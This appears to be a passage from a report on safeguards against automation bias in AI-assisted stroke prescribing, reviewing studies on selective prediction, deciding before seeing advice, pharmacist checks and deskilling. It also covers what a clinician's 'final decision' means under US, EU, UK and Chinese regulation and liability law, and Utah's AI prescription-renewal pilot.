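Another approach is selective prediction, in which the software hides suggestions that are likely to be wrong and leaves the clinician to decide without them. The software usually estimates how likely each suggestion is to be right and shows it only if the estimate meets a confidence threshold. The following invented figures are for 1,000 suggestions.

| Software's confidence | Suggestions | Right | Wrong |
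|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 600 | 582 | 18 |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 246 | 54 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 58 | 42 |

With a threshold of 70%, the software hides 42 wrong suggestions and 58 right ones. Raising the threshold to 90% hides 96 of the 114 wrong suggestions, but also 304 right ones. Which threshold is better depends on how well the prescribers do alone. If they would choose correctly in 70% of the cases in each of the two lower rows, hiding the bottom row makes sense, because the software is right in only 58% of those cases, but hiding the middle row would deprive them of advice that is right 82% of the time.

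A confidence threshold can't catch an error in a recommendation that the software rates as high-confidence. For example, if an LLM's summary leaves out the night nurse's note about possible atrial fibrillation, the software may recommend aspirin and clopidogrel with high confidence.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how clinicians react when software withholds advice. In the study, 259 American clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. An AI model gave a separate score for each cause. One group of clinicians saw all the scores, including the wrong ones, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong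 scores. The table covers the decisions for which the software withheld its score from the second group.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the message instead of the wrong scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment those scores had caused. But clinicians still left out needed treatment about as often as after a wrong score, and 11 percentage points more often than without any AI. They seem to have taken the message as a "no" to treatment, even though the researchers had made them confirm that it did not mean that.

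Every clinician did the three cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the later omissions. But unnecessary treatment returned to its original level, so tiredness would have to have affected only omissions. In an exploratory analysis, omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support at work and by only 2 points among those who had. Those who had used it were also older and more often physicians, so their practice with such tools may not explain the difference.

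The results may make selective prediction look better than it is, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. Software on a ward would have to use a substitute, such as how many of StrokeClassifier's models agree. Only about 11% of the scores hidden in the study were right, whereas 58% of the suggestions hidden with the 70% threshold in the example above would be right.

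The wording of the message could matter in stroke software. A neurologist might take "AF: the model defers to you" to mean that the patient probably has no AF. "Heart rhythm monitored for four hours only, AF not excluded" would be harder to misread, and she could see from it what to order next. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test messages of this kind.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A prescriber who writes down her own choice before seeing the suggestion has at least thought about the patient. She then has something to compare the suggestion with, as the doctors in the mock ward did. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that making an independent judgement first can reduce over-reliance.

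Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

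Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test closest to a treatment decision, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

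This is weaker evidence for showing the advice first than it looks. The AI alone scored 87%, compared with the doctors' 75%, so anything that made doctors follow it more would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues don't report separately how doctors did when the AI was wrong, which a hospital would need to know to choose the safer order. In the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis. The other group has no comparable figure, because its doctors didn't answer before seeing the analysis.

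*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares doctors who consulted an AI after making their own diagnosis with doctors who used it while reasoning. Accuracy improved substantially in both groups.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, and a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. Clinicians may also dislike it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on medical images, clinicians who had to decide first found the AI's advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among those who saw it straight away. The experiment had so few participants that this difference could be due to chance. Those who decided first also gave the AI much lower ratings for saving time.

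If the software is an LLM, having the doctor answer first can also make the software's analysis less independent. Doctors in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's "independent" list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had not. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint of the same trial, add that in 10% of the cases where doctors answered first, the AI failed to display the comparison of the two opinions that was the point of the design.

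Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested whether AI models copy a clinician's errors. They gave 61 published cases to each of 21 versions of eight models, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the reasoning was wrong, the models included the correct diagnosis in their answers less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by almost 30 for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected in the two settings where it reasoned more. The models also repeated many of the clinician's harmful next steps, including an average of 32.1% of those that expert raters thought could cause a death.

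Lopez and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps to 5.3%. Running a model 20 times costs more, and the filter could also discard good steps that the model produces only occasionally. The second was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure, which restored accuracy after wrong reasoning in the three models they tested.

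A simpler precaution is to have the software record its suggestion before it receives the prescriber's choice. This may not be enough for an LLM that reads the whole record. If the admitting doctor wrote "probably small-vessel disease" in the notes, the model's suggestion may partly repeat that opinion. The neurologist would then count the admitting doctor's guess twice, as if the software had reached it independently.

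### Required reasons, blank orders and missing data

Some software requires prescribers to give a reason when they reject a suggestion. The Dutch atrial fibrillation trial showed that these reasons can expose faults in the software, but the Swedish trial showed that doctors often just choose "other" instead of giving a specific reason.

Software could also require a reason for accepting a suggestion. The prescriber might have to enter whether the patient has AF and where she saw the evidence. This would add a few seconds to each order, and busy prescribers would probably settle on a stock phrase. No trial seems to have tested whether this requirement helps prescribers catch wrong suggestions.

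Leaving the drug field blank is another way to make acceptance less automatic, because the prescriber has to choose the drug herself. But typing an order by hand creates errors, especially in doses. A reasonable compromise might be to leave the choice of drug open and fill in the standard dose once she has chosen. Researchers don't appear to have used deliberately wrong suggestions to compare pre-ticked and blank stroke orders, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

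The screen could also list the data behind the suggestion and the data that are missing. For the invented 72-year-old woman, it might show that her AF field is empty, her only heart tracing was normal, and nobody has ordered longer monitoring. The closest test is from cancer care. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, evaluated an LLM-based system that lists several treatment options, what each depends on, and which unknown facts could change the plan. In an offline study, 250 Chinese physicians wrote plans for 40 cases, and the researchers scored how fully each plan met requirements set by an expert panel.

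The plans scored 53 points out of 100 without help, 61 when physicians could search the same knowledge base, and 66 with the system. The list of missing facts was only one part of the system, and the researchers didn't test it separately. Several of them work for the company that developed the system. A fuller written plan also may not lead to better treatment. The result suggests that displaying missing facts is worth trying, but it doesn't show that a neurologist would notice an empty AF field and act on it.

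### A second person

The pharmacist is the most established second check. McGovern's checklist covers more than the drug and dose. When the cause of a stroke is unknown, the pharmacist asks whether anyone has ordered prolonged heart monitoring to look for AF. Asking this could catch the most serious error in the woman's case. The pharmacist also confirms that the NIHSS score and time of onset are in the record, looks for signs of bleeding on the scan, checks the platelet count, and asks about supplements such as fish oil and ginkgo, which can add to the risk of bleeding. The checklist is advice and includes no data on how many errors pharmacists catch by following it.

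The best recent figure is the 46% of planted errors that the Singapore pharmacists found without an LLM. A rough calculation with the worked example from the previous section suggests what a second check could add. There, the doctors let 44 of the software's 100 errors through. A pharmacist who caught 46% of those would stop about 20 more:

Errors left: 44 × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 24

This is probably optimistic, because the errors that get past a doctor are likely to be harder to spot than the average planted error. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist checks independently. If she reads the same LLM summary as the neurologist, and the summary leaves out the AF, the drug will seem to fit the cause of the stroke and she will have no reason to object. A second check is therefore most useful if the pharmacist starts from the original record and sees the software's reasons only afterwards.

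Junior doctors can also consult a senior colleague. In the mock ward, doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion far more often than their seniors (70% against 28%), and as a result slightly more of the unsafe recommendations were stopped or referred to someone else. Asking was easy there, but in the middle of the night it means waking a consultant, and a junior doctor may think the call unnecessary if the software presents its recommendation as certain.

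The main drawback of having a second person review orders is the staff time it takes, and many hospitals don't have a pharmacist on the stroke ward at night. Some orders then wait until morning for review, and others go ahead without it.

### Loss of skill

All these safeguards depend on prescribers recognising a wrong suggestion, an ability they could lose after years of relying on the software. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

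Such a drop within a few months is worrying, but the study was observational. It compared different patients before and after, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from choosing a drug. A neurologist loses little if she stops adding up stroke risk scores in her head, since a calculator does it better. But if she stops reading heart tracings because the software reports the rhythm, she loses the skill she would need to catch AF that the software missed.

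No study seems to have measured how well clinicians prescribe without the software after months of regular use. Everett and colleagues list deskilling among the risks of medical AI, but their trial consisted of one-hour sessions, which were too short to detect it. Hospitals could measure deskilling fairly easily if prescribers recorded their own choice before seeing the suggestion. Specialists could then check a sample of those choices each year to see whether they get worse.

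Experience with patients may not correct the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. Most gave these patients more doses than other patients and judged the drug more effective in them. Their attitude to AI and their view of its reliability made no difference. This prescribing experiment tested what doctors learn while they can see the AI's label, but did not test how they perform after it is removed.

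### Thrombolysis and anticoagulation

Thrombolysis leaves little time for safeguards because brain tissue is dying. A doctor can't write out a full assessment before the team opens the software's suggestion, but she can tell them "eligible, no blood thinners, tenecteplase." The software should explain its suggestion with a few facts that the team can confirm aloud: the time of onset, the last dose of any anticoagulant, the blood sugar, and a scan without bleeding.

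Withholding advice is particularly risky in stroke care. If doctors take the lack of a recommendation as a reason not to treat, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have done, some patients will miss a drug that could have prevented disability. A message such as "time of last apixaban dose unknown" at least prompts someone to ask the family.

A second person can check the dose in seconds. At 0.25 mg per kilogram, a 60 kg patient needs 15 mg of tenecteplase. If its dosing table mistakenly listed 0.4 mg per kilogram, the software would suggest 24 mg. A warning triggered only by doses above the 25 mg maximum would not appear. A nurse or pharmacist would notice the error by working out the dose from the patient's weight and the hospital's printed protocol, but not by reading the number back from the screen.

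The decision to start an anticoagulant after a stroke is slower, and the OPTIMAS results suggest that taking one day for checks should do the patient little harm. The neurologist has time to record her own view of the stroke's cause, look at the heart tracing and compare her choice with the software's. The next morning, the pharmacist can review the record, check the dose against age, weight and creatinine, and make sure that the antiplatelet drugs stop. If the only evidence against AF is one normal tracing, a heart monitor may be the most useful thing to order that day.

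## What it takes for the clinician to hold the final decision

Hospitals, software companies and regulators often assure people that the clinician makes the final decision. This can mean that the clinician signs the order, could have chosen otherwise, or has weighed the reasons for and against the drug. Two invented cases show how much these meanings can differ.

At 3 a.m., a junior doctor covering several wards opens the record of a man with atrial fibrillation who had a stroke two days ago. The software has pre-filled an order for apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, starting immediately. She signs it and answers her next call. A neurologist later gets the same suggestion for another patient and reads the latest scan, which shows no bleeding and only a small area of damage. She agrees that an early start is reasonable and signs the order.

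### Signing, choosing and weighing

Both doctors signed, so both made the final decision in the weakest sense. A signature shows the pharmacist that the order is valid and identifies who is responsible for it, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked the suggestion.

Both could also have deleted the order, but the junior doctor is less free to do so than she appears. Suppose the man had a repeat scan in the evening, and the report of fresh bleeding is in his record but the software hasn't processed it. To reject the order, the junior doctor needs a reason to suspect a problem, a few minutes to open the report, and enough standing to depart from the unit's usual treatment without waking a consultant. If she lacks any of these, the "cancel" button is of little use to her. The hospital controls most of these conditions through staffing, training and the design of the order screen.

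Only the neurologist weighed any reasons, and she weighed only some of them. A brain scan can show bleeding, but it can't establish that the patient has atrial fibrillation (AF), which is the reason for giving apixaban. If the diagnosis came from an ECG machine's mistaken printout, she could read the scan perfectly and still sign the wrong order. Asking which errors would have changed a doctor's order is therefore more informative than asking whether the doctor "reviewed" it. Fresh bleeding would have changed the neurologist's order but a false diagnosis of AF would not, and neither would have changed the junior doctor's order.

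The junior doctor's conduct can still be reasonable in some cases. Doctors constantly rely on other people's reasoning, for instance when they follow a protocol that a senior colleague wrote for a group of patients. But somebody has to check that the patient belongs to that group, and nobody checked this in the 3 a.m. case.

### When American law exempts the software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support. The agency explains how it applies the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on 6 January 2026 and replaced with a new version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria come from the law itself. To escape regulation as a device, a software function must

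1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or an ECG tracing;
2. work with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines;
3. support a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment; and
4. be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

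Several functions described in earlier sections clearly make software a device. The examples in FDA (2026) include distinguishing ischaemic from haemorrhagic stroke on a scan and detecting AF in an ECG tracing. But software that uses a recorded diagnosis of AF to offer a prioritised list of treatments meets the exemption's criterion on recommendations, as does software that warns about drug interactions. A product that does all of this, as some stroke systems do, can be partly a device and partly exempt.

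FDA's 2026 revision relaxed the treatment of software that suggests a single option. The agency still regards a specific treatment output as more than a recommendation, so such software doesn't qualify for exemption from the device rules. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce those rules. This protects developers less than an exemption would because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, FDA can withdraw the policy for a product or a whole category.

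It is unclear how this applies to the hypothetical 72-year-old woman. With AF on record, both apixaban and rivaroxaban would be appropriate, so a program that displays only apixaban seems to fall outside the policy, while one that lists both could be exempt. But listing both doesn't better protect a prescriber who always takes the top item. The number of options that look appropriate also depends on the data, since aspirin with clopidogrel can look like the only sensible choice if AF is missing from the record.

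Urgency matters more for thrombolysis. FDA doesn't accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision allows independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for one. In its guidance, FDA also asserts that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The pathology experiment described earlier supports this only in part, since time pressure made errors larger but not more frequent. One of FDA's examples, which is very close to thrombolysis, is software that uses a radiologist's report or score of a suspected stroke patient's head CT to identify whether to start a specific drug. FDA classes this software as a device even though it doesn't analyze the scan itself. The developer then has to meet device requirements, which for many products include showing FDA evidence before sale.

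The apixaban order at 3 a.m. would probably count as less urgent. At a briefing for industry in March, FDA officials explained that the test is whether the decision leaves time to consider the basis of the advice, and that an acute care setting doesn't by itself make software a device (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). An anticoagulant can usually wait that long, but a junior doctor covering four wards may have no more time than a thrombolysis team. The FDA's test is based on the developer's intended use of the software, and the developer doesn't control night staffing.

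FDA's recommendations on independent review are quite demanding on paper. Developers should describe in plain language how the software works, which data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. Sources such as guidelines should have a date or version, and the output should point out missing or unexpected data. If a developer followed all this, the clinician could see that the atrial fibrillation field was empty or that a guideline was outdated. According to the officials at the briefing, an LLM can also qualify if it lets the clinician review the basis of its advice well enough. That may be difficult to establish, because the reasons an LLM writes aren't necessarily what produced its suggestion.

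However, the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let prescribers do, not what they actually do with it. The officials did not recommend specific usability tests to demonstrate adequate review, though the agency may ask for such evidence. A program could therefore satisfy the law even if hardly anyone opens its excellent explanations. The exemption helps ensure that clinicians could weigh the reasons, but whether they do is left to them and the hospital.

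### Europe, Britain and China

European law covers more of this software than US law does. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device if it checks a patient's data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, functions that the United States largely exempts. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs certification by an outside body. If the software also uses AI, that requirement makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act of 2024. A simple guideline program that only executes rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, but it could still be a medical device.

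Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the AI gives recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

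Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections. The Australian students in the prescribing experiment knew that the warnings could be wrong, and they still missed most of the dangerous drugs when the system failed to warn them. The requirements on authority and support could help the junior doctor more, because a hospital that takes them seriously would have to ask whether she can realistically reject an order at night. But the Act doesn't require her to examine each suggestion before signing.

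None of this binds stroke software yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that need certification under other laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly, so the duty could change before it takes effect.

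European data protection law restricts decisions with significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice ruled that the score itself could be such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally made the decision. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to a drug suggestion. If one did, the junior doctor's signature might not be enough to make the apixaban order a human decision.

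The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds them responsible for any prescription they sign, whatever prompted it. China's national health authorities went further in their 2022 rules for online clinics, which require the treating doctor to issue the prescription personally and prohibit the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Because those rules were written for online care, they don't settle what counts as a doctor's own decision on a ward with software like that in the 77-hospital trial.

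### Who may be liable

If a patient is harmed and sues, an American or British court will generally ask whether the doctor did what a competent colleague would have done. Following the software is not a defence in itself. Suppose the software misses a patient's AF and suggests aspirin and clopidogrel, and the neurologist signs the order. If the record contained a tracing that plainly showed AF, a competent neurologist would probably have read it, and she may well be liable. She probably isn't liable if the only evidence of AF was a letter in another hospital's files. The patient also has to prove that the wrong drug caused the harm, which is hard because some patients have another stroke even on the right one.

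A doctor who rejects correct advice is judged by the same test. If she gives aspirin to a patient with AF although the software suggested apixaban, she is departing from the guideline and needs a reason, such as a recent brain bleed. The software's log will also record that she saw the correct suggestion and overrode it.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered the combinations of right and wrong advice and concluded that current law mostly protects doctors who provide standard care, even if the AI correctly recommended something unusual that would have been better for the patient. The legally safest course for a doctor is therefore to use the software to confirm what she would have done anyway. Jurors may think similarly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had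 about 2,000 American adults judge invented cases. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it, but doctors who rejected advice to give non-standard care gained no comparable protection. Most suggestions for stroke patients follow guidelines, so these results give prescribers a legal reason to accept them. That may be good for patients on average, but it doesn't encourage prescribers to check the suggestions.

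The hospital can be liable as the doctor's employer and for its own mistakes, such as leaving an old dosing table in use. Claims against the developer are harder in the United States, where courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product and a developer can argue that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. Saying that clinicians make the final decision can therefore help a developer both avoid device regulation and defend a lawsuit. The EU has made claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software, and lets a court presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

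### Blame and control

Many critics object that the signature assigns blame to somebody with little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and she argues that in a partly automated system the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The junior doctor fits this description because she didn't buy the software, choose to pre-fill the order, or decide how many wards one doctor should cover. A mistake like hers is also predictable, since some doctors in the experiments with wrong suggestions gave up a right answer after seeing the advice.

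The usual argument for leaving the final decision to the prescriber is that only the prescriber sees the whole patient. The software has the record, but the doctor can notice a fresh bruise on a patient's head, learn from his daughter that he has fallen three times this month, or find out that he stopped taking tablets because he can't swallow them. These facts may not be in any database when the order is due. Being responsible for the order also gives the doctor a reason to look for them, and fewer people would look if nobody had to answer for it.

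A prescriber's ability to find out about the patient is a good reason to keep a clinician in charge of the order, but a much less convincing reason to blame her. The neurologist had read the scan and could examine her patient. The junior doctor may never have met the man she was prescribing for, and if so, she had less information about him than the software had. She should be responsible only for what she could reasonably have checked that night, and the hospital should be responsible for the conditions that made checking unrealistic.

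The hospital could also easily stop pre-filling anticoagulant orders overnight and leave them for the morning team, since few anticoagulants have to start at 3 a.m. Thrombolysis can't wait, so the hospital would need someone available who is able to reject the suggestion.

### Prescribing without a clinician's signature

Utah is testing whether some prescriptions need a clinician's decision. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a treatment plan. The patient answers questions online, and the AI reviews the prescription history, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements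 and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The pilot covers many of the drugs that stroke patients take for years. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* lists 190 medicines, including apixaban, rivaroxaban, aspirin, clopidogrel, ticagrelor, several statins and most common blood pressure drugs. Warfarin, which needs regular blood tests, is not on the list. The programme cannot be used for thrombolysis because it excludes injectable drugs and only renews what a patient already takes.

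Renewing a prescription can greatly benefit a stroke patient. A man with AF whose apixaban runs out on a Friday has no protection until somebody renews it. But a renewal can also prolong a mistake. If a hospital forgot to put a stop date on a 21-day course of clopidogrel, a 90-day renewal would extend it by months. The invented woman would need a lower dose of apixaban once she turned 80. The AI can't change a dose, so it would have to detect that she had reached that age and refer her to a physician. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that when a patient mentions a headache at renewal, someone needs to judge whether the drug is responsible. In a patient on an anticoagulant, that headache could be a brain bleed.

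Much depends on what the AI knows about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the pilot. In May 2026, the state considered requiring the pilot to have access to the health record of the patient's usual provider. Without that record, the system may have to rely on the patient to know why clopidogrel was prescribed and for how long.

The pilot began with physician involvement, although news reports in January described the renewals as free of it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal about three months after the launch, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians are due to withdraw in stages. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions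 in Utah* reports that they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI then handles that class alone. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, instead describes a review of the first 250 patients, which could include very few on anticoagulants.

Even 250 renewals per class is a small sample for rare but serious errors. If the physicians found no dangerous renewal among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%:

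1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. At those rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 that a physician would have held back for the moment. The physicians judged the cases on information the AI had gathered, so their agreement, like the acceptance rates of hospital prescribers, can't show whether they would have found something the AI never asked about.

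The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, also allows an unusual arrangement in which a clinician is named on a prescription without having chosen the drug or weighed any reasons. The state's licensing division promises not to act against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The promise covers only professional discipline, so injured patients can still sue. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, but Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear on the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget.

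Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state has instead expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once, by up to 12 more.

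The law is unsettled outside Utah. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether existing definitions of a "prescriber" exclude AI, and how far a pharmacist must check a renewal that no human decided on. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would resolve part of this at the federal level by letting an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to committee. The Associated Press report implies that it had not become law by July 2026.

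The bill has no list of permitted drugs and isn't limited to renewals, so in principle it could cover a first prescription of apixaban or even thrombolysis. But the bill would require authorisation from both the FDA and the state, whereas Utah's pilot began with only state authorisation.
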